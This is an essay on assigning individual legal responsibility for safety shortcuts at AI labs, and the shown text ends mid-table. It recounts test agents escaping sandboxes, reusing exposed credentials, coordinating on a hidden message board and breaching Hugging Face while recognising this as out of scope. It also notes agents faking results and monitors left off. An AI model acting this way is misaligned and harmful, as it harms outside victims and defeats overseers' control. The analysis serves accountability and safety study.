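# Proving individual culpability for safety shortcuts made by many people in AI labs

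## What must be proved against one person, and how labs divide decisions

Individual culpability for a safety shortcut is one person's legal or moral responsibility for a test, safeguard or review that their AI company skipped, shortened or weakened to save time or money. These companies, usually called AI labs, build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day. Before customers can use such a model, staff test it for dangerous abilities, such as helping with biological weapons or cyberattacks. If the lab weakens those tests and harm follows, an injured person or a government will normally pursue the company first. Working for a company that behaved badly is not an offence, so whoever brings a case against an individual must show what that person did or failed to do and, under most laws, what they knew or should have known.

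### The many-hands problem

The many-hands problem is the difficulty of holding any one person responsible for an outcome to which many people contributed. Political theorists and philosophers explained why it arises in large organisations long before AI labs existed. The phrase comes from Dennis Thompson's *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), which argued that so many officials are involved in a modern state's decisions that moral responsibility is hard to assign to any of them.

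Thompson thought the two usual answers distorted the idea of responsibility. One is to blame whoever is at the top, which can become a ritual. Martin Winterkorn resigned as Volkswagen's chief executive over the emissions-cheating scandal, accepting responsibility while denying wrongdoing, as Quartz reported in *When a company does something wrong*. The other answer is to blame only the organisation. Thompson (2014) objected in *Responsibility for Failures of Government* that this makes every member equally guilty or excuses them all, whatever each of them did. The staff feel the consequences anyway. *The Problem of Many Hands* (Thompson, 2004) restates his own view that people are responsible for outcomes insofar as they cause them and do not act in ignorance or under compulsion. He argued that, by this test, individuals in organisations are personally responsible more often than either answer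 suggests.

*The Problem of Many Hands* (van de Poel, Nihlén Fahlquist and colleagues, 2011) later defined the problem more strictly, as a gap in the distribution of responsibility. As quoted in a Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review, their 2015 book, *Moral Responsibility and the Problem of Many Hands*, describes the gap as a case in which one can reasonably hold the group responsible for an outcome, but none of its members. This can happen when knowledge is divided among the members. If four people each hold one fact, and only the four facts together point to danger, the group could have foreseen the harm but no member could.

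The same name covers two situations. In one, nobody was at fault, because each person acted sensibly on the information they had, but their actions combined badly. In the other, somebody was at fault, but outsiders cannot trace who. Martin van Hees, in *Moral Responsibility and Mechanism Design*, starts from the second, assuming that responsible individuals exist but that the evidence to identify them is missing or too expensive to gather. The difference matters for anyone drafting a law, because better records and wider powers of search only help when there is a fault to trace. When there is none, the only remedy is to give somebody a new duty.

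Even when the facts are fully known, the party most at fault may not be the one blamed. *Moral Responsibility in R&D Networks* (Doorn, 2011) retells a teaching case about a television tower in Texas in 1982. A firm called Riggers was hoisting the last section of the antenna when equipment on its side got in the way of the lifting cables. Riggers asked the designer, Antenna Engineering, for help, and then for permission to remove the equipment. The designer declined to help, and it refused permission because it had borne the liability on an earlier job when a crew put such equipment back wrongly. Riggers improvised an extension and asked the designer to check the plan, but the designer declined, again for fear of liability. The bolts failed and five people died. Tests later showed that the bolt material had half the shear strength it should have had, and Riggers had underestimated the stress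 on the bolts by a factor of seven. On those figures the miscalculation was the larger error, yet the bolt maker was sued and settled, while the other two firms lost no money.

### Duty, conduct, causation and fault

Lawyers break a case against an individual into elements. The details vary by country and by offence, but four elements recur.

The person must have had a duty, which may come from a statute, a contract or the person's position. A lab's published safety policy is a weaker source, since it is the company's promise and does not by itself oblige any particular employee.

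There must also be an act, such as signing a misleading summary, or an omission, such as keeping quiet about a bad test result. Courts generally punish an omission only where the person had a duty to act.

That conduct must also have caused the harm. The usual first test is whether the harm would have happened anyway. If an engineer keeps quiet about a bad result, but the executives would have released the model even if they had seen it, the silence made no difference to the outcome, however wrong it was. When many people are involved, every defendant can try a version of this argument. Thompson responds by describing the outcome more narrowly. Perhaps nobody can identify one individual as the cause of the environmental damage from a huge oil spill, but investigators may well find who caused the failure to take the usual precautions in drilling the well. Legislators can do the same thing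 by making the skipped precaution itself the offence, so that a prosecutor no longer has to connect it to an injury. Thompson concedes that under this narrower description, the harm may still be far larger than the sum of the lapses, even after everyone has answered for their own.

The last element is fault, meaning something blameworthy in the person's mind or conduct. Van de Poel, speaking to Quartz, distinguished people who knew that something could go wrong from people who could have known, with "all shades in between". A legislature has to decide where in that range fault begins.

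### Fault standard, standard of proof, burden of proof

A fault standard is what the accusing side must show about a person's mind or conduct. The American Law Institute's Model Penal Code of 1962, a template for many US state criminal codes, defines four: purpose, knowledge, recklessness and negligence. The table adds two that matter in company cases and ranks all six from hardest to easiest to prove. The ranking is approximate because courts in different countries define the standards differently.

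| Fault standard | What the accusing side must show | Example: a manager approves a release although a required test never ran |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | The person aimed at the breach or the harm | The manager wanted the test left out |
| Knowledge | The person was actually aware of the relevant facts | The manager knew that the test had not run |
| Recklessness | The person saw a serious and unjustified risk and went ahead | The manager thought the test might well not have run, and approved anyway |
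| Reason to know | The person had facts from which a sensible person would have realised the truth | The manager had a results sheet with a blank line where the test belonged |
| Negligence, including the reasonable-steps standard | The person fell short of the care that someone in that post should take | The manager had set up no check that the tests ran |
| Strict liability | The prohibited act or outcome, with no proof of fault | The manager approved the release, and the test had not run |

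Where liability requires knowledge, courts treat wilful blindness as knowledge. A manager is wilfully blind if they believe a test probably failed and, for that reason, deliberately avoid opening the report. Carelessness about the report is not enough.

Reason to know and the reasonable-steps standard are next to each other in the table, but they can lead to different results in a large organisation. Suppose nobody sent the manager the results sheet. A case based on reason to know fails, because the manager had no facts from which to realise that anything was wrong. Under the reasonable-steps standard, the accusing side can still argue that a person in that post should have made sure the sheet arrived. Thompson similarly argues, in discussing ignorance as an excuse, that an executive need not have foreseen a particular subordinate's specific lapse to be responsible, because some patterns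 of fault are so common in organisations that any competent official should expect them and take precautions.

The standard of proof is how convincing the evidence must be, and it differs between criminal and civil cases. Criminal courts in Britain and the United States convict only on proof beyond reasonable doubt, while most civil claims require only that a fact be more likely than not. Expert evidence that a missing test would *probably* have caught a defect can therefore be enough to prove causation in a civil claim but not in a criminal trial.

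The burden of proof is the duty to prove a point. The accuser usually has it, but legislators sometimes shift it to the accused. For example, under section 40 of Britain's Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, a person accused of failing to do what was reasonably practicable must prove that doing more was not reasonably practicable.

Public debate often confuses the fault standard, the standard of proof and the burden of proof. Someone who complains that "you could never prove the boss knew" might mean that the statute requires knowledge, which a lower fault standard would address. They might mean that the evidence is too thin for a criminal conviction, though a civil penalty might still succeed. Or they might mean that only the accused can say what happened, which is an argument about the burden of proof. The three also vary independently. In an English trial for gross negligence manslaughter,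 for example, the prosecutor need not show that the accused knew of the danger but must prove every element of the offence beyond reasonable doubt.

### From training run to release

A frontier model is first trained for weeks or months on thousands of chips, which adjust its internal numbers until it predicts text well. Further training teaches it to follow instructions and refuse some requests. Evaluators test what it can do, other staff build safeguards such as filters on its answers, and someone writes up the results for the people who will approve or block the release. "Release" here covers both use inside the lab and sale to customers, and internal use often comes first. The OpenAI agents that broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in 2026 were running in an internal evaluation.

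OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to show how the company meets Californian and European rules, describes how it tests models before deployment. Each model goes through a set of evaluations, with performance levels fixed in advance to indicate that it may have reached a higher tier of risk. Staff add evidence from expert red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave) and from outside evaluators. OpenAI treats one-off test results as a lower bound on what a model can do, and it calls the final determination a holistic judgment on all the evidence. This approach is scientifically sensible, but it makes causation harder to prove, because a defendant can say that a missing test was only one input among many and might not have changed anyone's mind.

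The older document, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, revised in April 2025, sets out the chain of command. OpenAI (2026) calls it the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. Under the framework, the Safety Advisory Group, a cross-functional group of company leaders, reviews written reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards, assesses the remaining risk and recommends what safeguards the model needs. According to OpenAI's announcement of the revision, the group also advises on whether the model is safe enough to deploy. The company's leadership can approve or reject that advice. The board's Safety and Security Committee sits above leadership, and OpenAI (2025) described it as having authority to delay a major release until safety concerns are resolved. The advisers therefore cannot block a launch by themselves, and leadership can overrule them without breaking the framework.

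Passive wording can make it harder for a prosecutor to identify who approved a model. OpenAI writes that where the remaining risk is acceptable, a model "may be approved for continued development and internal use", but the sentence does not identify an approver. Thompson criticised the same construction in the official report on the attacks of 11 September 2001, which said that information "was not shared" and analysis "was not pooled", because readers could not learn from it who had failed to do these things. The *Preparedness Framework* does identify the approver as "OpenAI Leadership", but that is a group, so finding the individual would take meeting minutes or messages. OpenAI also undertakes to document why it considers a model's risks acceptable, which helps by leaving a written record.

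Earlier versions of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, first released in September 2023, committed the company to maintaining the post of Responsible Scaling Officer. The chief executive and that officer together decided whether a model's safeguards were sufficient. This comes close to Thompson's preferred solution to the many-hands problem, which is to designate particular overseers in advance so that everyone knows whom to blame if the oversight fails. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy around published Risk Reports, which include its reasons for continuing with development and deployment. If Anthropic justifies going ahead partly by arguing that a model adds little to the risk other developers' models already create, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must now both approve, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Since April 2026 the Trust, a separate body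 with power to elect board members, can also request outside review of Risk Reports and must approve the choice of reviewers.

The 2025 versions of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework require a safety case, a written argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, for any model that has reached one of the company's danger thresholds. A corporate governance council, rather than one officer, must find the argument adequate before the model's general release.

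At all three labs, the people who run the tests send a document to different people, who make the decisions. Thompson noticed the effect of such a division in other organisations, where those who knew about a defect may have lacked the power to fix it, and those with the power may not have known about it, "though often they should have known". The labs' published frameworks describe how decisions should be made, which is weak evidence of how a particular decision was made. Anthropic gave a rare account of how practice had differed from its policy in October 2024, when it reviewed the policy's first year. It had finished one round of evaluations three days late, and some of its tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's best performance. The company judged the risk minimal. The delay was hardly a safety shortcut, since staff used the extra days to improve the tests. The weaker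 tests are closer to a shortcut, but Anthropic gave no motive for them and identified nobody. It has since widened the channels through which employees can report breaches of the policy, and those reports could help show who knew what, and when.

### An invented example

A hypothetical lab is preparing to release a new model. The chief executive sets a launch date. To meet it, the product head cuts a six-week safety review to ten days. The evaluation lead cannot fit eight tests into ten days, so she drops two. During the other six, an engineer sees a warning result, enters it in the test log and tells nobody. The safety head then signs a summary for leadership that mentions neither the dropped tests nor the warning, and the lab releases the model on schedule. The model harms people through a fault that the two dropped tests would probably have caught.

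| Person | What the person did | Knew before release | Did not know before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | Fixed the launch date | The date and the commercial reasons for it | That the review had shrunk, that two tests were missing, that a warning existed |
| Product head | Cut the review from six weeks to ten days | The normal length of the review and the new one | Which tests the evaluation lead dropped; the warning |
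| Evaluation lead | Dropped two of eight tests | Which tests were missing and what they were for | The warning, which sat unread in the log |
| Engineer | Saw the warning and only logged it | The warning result | That two other tests had not run |
| Safety head | Signed the summary | That the review had taken ten days instead of six weeks | That two tests were missing; the warning. The safety head did not ask which tests had run |

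Nobody in the table knew both that tests were missing and that one of the remaining tests had produced a warning. The evaluation lead and the engineer each knew one of these facts, but neither could move the launch date. The chief executive could move it but knew the least about the review. Together, the facts in the third column were all the lab needed to stop and look again. This fits the pattern van de Poel and colleagues describe, in which an outcome is foreseeable for the group but much less clearly so for any one member. Board committee members who relied on the signed summary would have learned of neither the missing tests nor the warning.

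## The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing bypassed the controls meant to isolate them and attacked Hugging Face, a company whose platform hosts AI models and datasets. An agent is an AI system that works through a long task without a person approving each step. Nobody at OpenAI told the agents to attack anyone, but staff had been seeing parts of the problem since late May. They also made at least two decisions that kept the agents in a position to attack, leaving one test running in June and restarting testing in July.

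Most of what the public knows about those decisions comes from a technical report that OpenAI released on 26 August and the accompanying summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the risk of people losing control of AI, and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, released their own findings the same day. Their *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) concentrated on what the agents did and why.

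### What staff knew, and when

OpenAI ran the agents in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers with little or no internet access. The agents could still fetch software through Artifactory, a package store that OpenAI hosted internally. They misused it to leave messages for one another and to reach the internet.

Staff first noticed the activity around 26 May, when an internal team saw an agent using the improvised message board and saw instances of internet access that the rules disallowed. OpenAI does not say whom the team told or how serious the activity looked. These details matter because, on the same day, agents were using Hugging Face login tokens they had found exposed online to write to the site and set up a relay there. If the team saw this, it had watched agents misuse accounts on the platform they would later attack, but it knew much less if it saw only an agent opening a web page.

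On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged agents scanning the research network. Responders traced the scan to ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws, and found that agents were using Artifactory to post messages to each other and to reach other systems. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to be stopped. This is the clearest case in the chronology of identifiable people knowing relevant facts and making a choice. OpenAI gives no reasons for the advice. Agents had obtained administrator access to Artifactory on 26 June, but the earliest discovery of evidence of this that OpenAI mentions was in July.

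Artifactory crashed late on 4 July under the volume of agent activity. The next day responders found that someone or something had taken administrator-level control of it. They took it offline, cancelled the agents' credentials, closed the route the agents had used and brought up a rebuilt version, which happened to wipe the message board. On 6 July OpenAI reported the flaw to JFrog, which makes Artifactory. Cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July, about two days after responders opened the incident.

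These staff responded quickly and treated the event as a software flaw. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know that the message board existed or understand why communication between agents mattered. Yet the on-call responders had identified the message board eight days earlier. Both statements can be true if nobody told the leaders about the June finding. Investigators will want the record of the 27 June alert and a list of the people who received it. Any leader who received the record had reason to know, but if none did, the reasonable-steps standard is more promising.

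Agents had regained internet access by 8 July and were inside Hugging Face's systems by 11 July. Nobody at OpenAI noticed for another week. When Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an unknown party had attacked it, OpenAI contacted it the next day as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data had been affected. Responders began stopping the tests about five and a half hours after a new alert on 19 July, and linked the tests to the attack on Hugging Face on 20 July. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, likewise concluded from the available evidence that OpenAI had been unaware for roughly a week.

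Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) described a company that missed several warnings and failed to act on them. In its technical report of 26 August, OpenAI wrote that with hindsight some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, but in its summary of the same date it wrote that they "should have". A lawyer arguing negligence would much rather quote "should have", although it is an admission by the company and doesn't identify any individual.

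| Who | What they knew, on OpenAI's account | What OpenAI has not disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Internal team, late May | An agent was using the message board; some agents had disallowed internet access | Whether the team told anyone; whether it saw the use of Hugging Face accounts |
| On-call responders, 27 June | Agents in a security test were scanning the network and using Artifactory as a message board | Why they advised against stopping the test; whether they had the power to stop it |
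| Responders, 5 July | Someone or something had administrator-level control of Artifactory | Whether they had read the June record; what they told the leaders |
| Leaders of detection and response, 5–7 July | OpenAI says only that they were unaware of the message board and of its significance | Whether anyone had sent them the May or June findings |
| Whoever approved the restart, 7 July | Nothing disclosed | Who it was, on what advice, and with what conditions |

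Two accounts hint that more people knew about the risk. According to CNAS, an OpenAI employee told TIME that related incidents had been happening internally "for a while". *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, another think tank, cites media reports that someone had warned OpenAI that its training approach could lead to incidents like this one. Neither source identifies who gave a warning or who received it. An investigator could follow these leads, but a court could do little with them as they are.

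### Testing with fewer safeguards and no monitors

OpenAI had fewer safeguards on these tests than on the products it sells, for two quite different reasons. One was that staff deliberately switched off the classifiers, filters that normally block dangerous cybersecurity requests, because a test with the filters on would measure the filters as well as the model. That decision does not fit the definition of a safety shortcut, since its purpose was accurate testing, but it meant that everything else around the agents had to be more secure.

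The other gap is harder to defend. OpenAI had monitors that checked a model's chain of thought, the working it writes out before it acts, for signs of misbehaviour. It ran them on many of its frontier training runs and on most internal use of its coding agents, but not on these tests. A monitor that reads and raises alarms would not have spoiled the measurements in the way a filter would. The technical report explains only that monitoring had historically concentrated on internal coding rather than research work. OpenAI has not said whether someone left the tests out to save computing power or engineering time, which would be a safety shortcut, or whether nobody thought about it, which would be an oversight and possibly a negligent one.

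According to OpenAI, the monitoring system it had in place by late August would have caught the early activity and paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is useful evidence on causation, but the August system may be better than anything staff could have switched on in early July. The person who got the page also might not have acted, since in June people got an alert, looked into it and let the test continue.

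OpenAI has since required responders to the most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This rule would probably have changed the outcome in July if the monitors had been on. It also gives the on-call engineer a precise duty to breach, but the executive who decides how many monitors to run still has only a vague one.

### What the published accounts leave out

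OpenAI states that its report covers technical lessons and that a review of how it responds to such incidents is continuing. This technical focus shows in the chronology at the end, which logs the agents' actions to the minute but omits the two human decisions that matter most here, the on-call advice of 27 June and the restart on 7 July. The body of the report mentions each decision in a single sentence.

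OpenAI's plan of action says the company will "clarify decision rights", which covers who may pause or terminate an activity and who approves restarting it. This suggests that the rights were unclear before. Unclear rights would help an on-call engineer accused of failing to stop the test, but would count against whoever should have settled them. A lawyer would need other evidence, though, because under Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, US courts do not admit later safety improvements as proof of earlier negligence, partly so that companies are not afraid to make them.

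The outside investigation does not fill the gap because it was not designed to. Wijk and colleagues agreed with OpenAI on seven questions: which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they concealed anything, how they collaborated, and whether the test itself encouraged them. The agreement left out the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation. Almost all the data dated from 7 July or later, after all the decisions in the table. The three investigators spent six days on site and spoke in some depth with nine researchers, mainly to understand the agents and the datasets. They took no payment from OpenAI. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published text, but the investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions apart from what they note. Their work is good evidence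 about the agents, but it does not independently check OpenAI's account of its own staff.

### Whether US hacking law could reach a person

The obvious statute is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. Its central offences apply to someone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026), an article for the news site CyberScoop, quotes the Justice Department's policy, which sets a strict knowledge standard. To show that the defendant acted knowingly or intentionally, prosecutors must be ready to prove that the defendant "was aware of the facts" at the time that made the access unauthorised.

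The manager who approved the restart on 7 July did not access Hugging Face's computers, so a prosecutor would first have to persuade a court to treat the agents' access as the manager's own. The prosecutor would then have to show that the manager knew, between 10 and 13 July, that agents were using other people's credentials on Hugging Face. According to OpenAI, nobody at the company knew this until 20 July. Proof of wilful blindness would also suffice, but nothing OpenAI has published shows it or rules it out.

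The Act's offence of recklessly causing damage applies only to someone who intentionally accessed the computer without authorisation. Prosecutors therefore need to prove only recklessness about the damage, but they still have to prove that the unauthorised access was intentional. Victims can also bring civil claims under the Act, which have a lower standard of proof, but they must still show an intentional violation.

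Leonard Bailey, who used to head the cybersecurity unit of the Justice Department's computer crime section, told Johnson that he would not consider a charge under the Act as it stands. He was also unsure that amending it would help, because such laws are supposed to be technology-neutral. Others Johnson interviewed preferred the Federal Trade Commission, state regulators, civil suits or new laws. The AI Agent Accountability Act is one proposal for a new law.

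Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, made the opposite point to a Senate hearing in late September. He said that if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee" in any of the long reports on the incident, the result would "read like a criminal indictment" that contained the defendant's confession. This is a fair description of the conduct, because the agents wrote that their actions were probably unauthorised and carried on, which would be excellent proof of knowledge in a human employee. But the substitution also assumes that a person with a guilty mind did the hacking. That is the one element missing from the real case, since no such person is known to exist at OpenAI. Ohm's comparison therefore works better as an argument for changing the law than as a description of current law.

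Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at the firm Rimon Law, thinks knowledge can build up over time. The first company to suffer such an incident could say it hadn't known its agents would behave that way. After a second, third or fourth, he told Johnson, "we can't say that anymore". Agents have misbehaved many times. METR had documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. California says OpenAI told the state's investigators that it had lost control of agents in testing more than 80 times, of which it had made 27 public, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. Possibly only a few of the incidents in either count were attacks on outsiders.

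I think Kajunju's argument proves recklessness more readily than knowledge. Someone who knows that agents sometimes break out knows about a risk, but the Justice Department's test concerns knowledge of the facts of a particular intrusion. The argument is also about what a company has learned, while a case against an individual needs evidence that the person knew about the earlier incidents. The argument is much stronger for events after July. California alleges that on 20 September, after OpenAI had tightened its security, an agent in a training run escaped its sandbox and contacted an outside chatbot. Staff systems detected this within minutes, but the run continued for two more hours before human reviewers intervened. Whoever was responsible for an automatic shutdown that autumn could hardly claim to be surprised that an agent had escaped.

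### "Rogue agents" and management decisions

Several critics think the discussion so far dwells too much on the agents. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, object to the words "rogue", "autonomous" and "misaligned" for what happened. They argue that what a model produces results from human processes and decisions. People at OpenAI set the goals and the guardrails, and there is no evidence that the agents were impossible to control. They would call the event an "AI model hazard", meaning a conventional failure of operational and technical safeguards. They warn that an investigator who starts by asking why the model misbehaved risks building the company's defence for it, because the incident then looks like something new that nobody could have expected.

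To make the point, they set out a 64-day sequence, from the first observation on 26 May to 29 July, when OpenAI found and shut down a last copy of the model family. The sequence is broadly persuasive, but it makes the June decision to let the test run look worse than the evidence allows. They mention about 1,200 agents exchanging more than 70,000 messages in the entry for 27 June. Wijk and colleagues counted those messages on the board that agents set up on 8 July, eleven days later, so the responders who let the test run cannot have known about them.

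OpenAI's own experiments support the claim about control. When OpenAI reran the test with the instructions and software that its customers use, the agents' tendency to compromise outside systems fell more than a hundredfold. The result is preliminary, but it suggests that an easy precaution was available. OpenAI accurately describes the agents' acts as "dangerous actions that no human directed", but this doesn't answer the complaint, which is about what people failed to prevent.

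The best argument for examining the agents' behaviour is that one cannot judge the human decisions without understanding it. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents' instructions told them to use only one specified vulnerability. Most of the agents that found the message board while the attack was developing joined in, and their written reasoning shows that they recognised it as out of scope and unethical. An account that covers only the badly sealed sandbox leaves that out, and a company that fixed only the sandbox might misjudge the next incident. One of the investigators, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the episode "a major warning shot".

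Evidence about the model can also count against people. In its later review, OpenAI found that agents had tried to probe systems outside their task more often as a training run that fed into the main model progressed. Anyone who had looked at those figures before July would have had reason to know how the model might behave. OpenAI says it worked this out only afterwards, but only someone studying the model's behaviour would think to question that.

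I find Nguyen and colleagues convincing about the company. Under a reasonable-steps standard, "the agents went rogue" is a weak defence, because containing the agents was the company's job. But it remains a real defence under a knowledge standard, however it is worded, since nobody knew precisely because the agents acted on their own initiative. Their argument also goes no further than "decisionmakers" and "management", which directs the inquiry to the right level of the company but doesn't identify which individuals to investigate.

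### Incidents at other labs

Johnson also lists Anthropic, Meta and Google among the companies whose models have carried out hacks of this kind. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests going back to April, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). In one respect, fault is easier to assign for a misconfigured test than for the Hugging Face break-in, where OpenAI's agents relied on previously unknown software flaws. Someone usually made the wrong setting, and a log may show who.

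An outside contractor complicates this further. If one firm builds or hosts the test environment and the lab supplies the model, the contractor knows what the environment is connected to and the lab knows what the model can do, but neither necessarily knows both. A prosecutor would have to read the contract to find out who was supposed to check that the sandbox was closed, and the contract might not assign that task to anyone. In the Texas tower collapse, a similar split between firms left the lifting plan unchecked by the designer, who had refused to review it.

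In one Anthropic test, the company's model, Claude, broke out of a sandbox because a simulated user had explicitly told it to, but it did not go on to hack any third party, as IAPS points out. At Hugging Face, the agents broke into an outside company without any human asking them to. A hacking prosecution needs both an instruction to break in and an outside victim.

### The dismissal of three safety researchers

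In the first days of October, it emerged that OpenAI had dismissed three people who worked on safety. Two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on its investigation of the breach, and Korbak was METR's technical point of contact. The third, Jasmine Wang, was a programme manager on the safety team. OpenAI said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*).

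In a joint letter published on 8 October, the three denied leaking concerns about OpenAI's Astra model to the news site The Information and denied doing anything improper in their dealings with METR. They were worried that OpenAI would use the dismissals to justify giving outside auditors less access. Each also gave an individual account. Korbak said OpenAI told him verbally, without details, that it was dismissing him for the way he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Balesni said the company told him he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations, which he took as an accusation of leaking company secrets. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* reports that he denied it and called the dismissal pretextual. Wang said OpenAI told her it was dismissing her for opening an executive's email. She said she had been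 given access for recruiting work and had asked the IT department to remove it, but it had not done so.

OpenAI said all three had broken its information policies more than once and that the breaches went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. In an internal memo that the company shared with NPR, an unnamed research leader wrote that OpenAI strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations and that "we do not terminate employees for raising concerns". METR declined to comment. OpenAI has not published the specific violations, so outsiders cannot tell which version is right. Nguyen and colleagues call the dismissals "telling", but the timing alone does not prove a motive.

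These dismissals could affect how individual culpability is proved, although they were not a sanction for the breach and Forlini notes that OpenAI did not link them to it. Because the published accounts leave out the staff decisions, proof will have to come from internal messages and from people willing to explain them. Korbak and Balesni are likely witnesses. Their former colleagues have seen two people who dealt with outside investigators lose their jobs, and may be more careful about what they write down, even if whistleblower law protects them.

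### Inquiries and lawsuits up to November 2026

Hugging Face, the victim, was the first to report the intrusion to law enforcement, and did so before it knew who was behind it. After OpenAI came forward, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he strongly believed there was "no malicious intent", according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Delangue's opinion does not bind prosecutors, but it makes a charge based on intent less attractive to them.

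Fifteen state attorneys general wrote to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, in early August and directed the company to preserve everything relating to the intrusion, according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026). The letter may have been the most useful step anyone took toward a case against an individual, because companies routinely delete the kind of messages that could fill the gaps in the table above by showing who received the June record and who approved the restart.

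According to Nguyen and colleagues, by early November a Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and the attorneys general of California, Alabama, Montana and Florida were also pursuing the matter. Alabama's attorney general named Altman alongside the company when he announced his investigation. Florida had already sued OpenAI and Altman in June, but that civil case, described in Fischer's *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman*, is about ChatGPT and predates the breach.

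California went furthest when its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued over the breach in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. It rejects the idea that the systems went rogue and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", arguing that OpenAI chose to test models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. The state is suing for public nuisance and for unfair competition, which includes an allegation that OpenAI misled the public about how safely it ran its tests. No court has ruled on these claims. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, the state wants court orders, the surrender of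 any profits from the alleged misconduct, and $2,500 from each defendant for every violation it proves. In CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the lawsuit seemed to single the company out over a challenge that every major lab had identified.

The named defendants are OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. The state also lists "Does 1–100", placeholders for parties it may identify later, who could include individuals. The complaint attributes knowledge to OpenAI as a whole, which is enough for a civil case against a company but would not be enough to convict the person who approved the restart. Published accounts of the inquiries up to mid-November 2026 report no criminal charge against any individual over the breach, and no fine or other official penalty.

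## The GPT-4o launch and the lawsuits that name Sam Altman

California's lawsuit over the Hugging Face breach names only companies so far. Other plaintiffs have sued Sam Altman himself, mostly over OpenAI's earlier decision to launch GPT-4o in May 2024 after a single week of testing for catastrophic risks. The parents of a boy who died by suicide in spring 2025 claim that Altman forced that schedule on his staff. The public evidence consists of press reports and allegations, and no reported ruling has resolved the dispute.

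### One week of tests

In the summer of 2024, the Washington Post first reported that members of OpenAI's safety team had felt pressure to rush a new testing protocol to meet a launch date set by the company's leaders. The report, which the Sun Journal reprinted, cited three people familiar with the matter, who withheld their names for fear of retaliation. OpenAI had invited employees to a launch party before testing began. One of the three said "We basically failed at the process" and complained that the company had planned the party before knowing whether the model was safe.

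The protocol was the Preparedness Framework, and GPT-4o was OpenAI's first big chance to apply it. The tests looked for extreme dangers, such as helping someone build a biological weapon. Employees expected GPT-4o to pass, but many were dismayed that the company treated the protocol as an afterthought.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Lindsey Held, replied that the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process", but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful. An unnamed representative of the preparedness team told the Post that a week had been enough to complete the tests, but that the timing had been "squeezed" and this was "not the best way to do it". In April he had discussed the tight schedule with company leaders, including Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer. They agreed that if the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the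 team had already tested. The team then rehearsed the tests and lined up human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. It also warned the Safety Advisory Group that it would have limited time to analyse the results.

Both sides describe a tight schedule and a single week of tests, but they disagree about whether the hurry did any damage. Whether the week was a safety shortcut depends on how long the tests should have taken, and nobody in the Post's report gives the original plan. The evidence of a shortcut is stronger for the review afterwards, because OpenAI's representative said the advisers had less time than they might have wanted, and Held promised more time in future.

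### What the Raines allege about Altman

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, began using ChatGPT regularly for schoolwork in September 2024 and died on 11 April 2025. His parents, Matthew and Maria, sued that August. The original complaint, Tech Justice Law Project's *Raine v. OpenAI*, already named Altman as a defendant. In the amended version, Edelson PC's *Raine v. OpenAI*, the parents allege that GPT-4o validated Adam's suicidal thoughts, gave him information about methods and drew him away from his family. They claim, under both strict liability and negligence, that the product was defective and lacked proper warnings.

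The plaintiffs allege that Altman learned in spring 2024 that Google would present a new model on 14 May, and that he moved the GPT-4o launch from later in the year to 13 May. They say this cut months of planned safety evaluation to a week, and that when safety staff demanded more time for red-teaming, Altman "personally overruled them".

| Point | The Washington Post's report | The Raines' allegation | OpenAI's reply to the Post |
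|---|---|---|---|
| Who set the date | OpenAI's leaders, with no individual singled out | Altman, to launch a day before Google | No answer reported |
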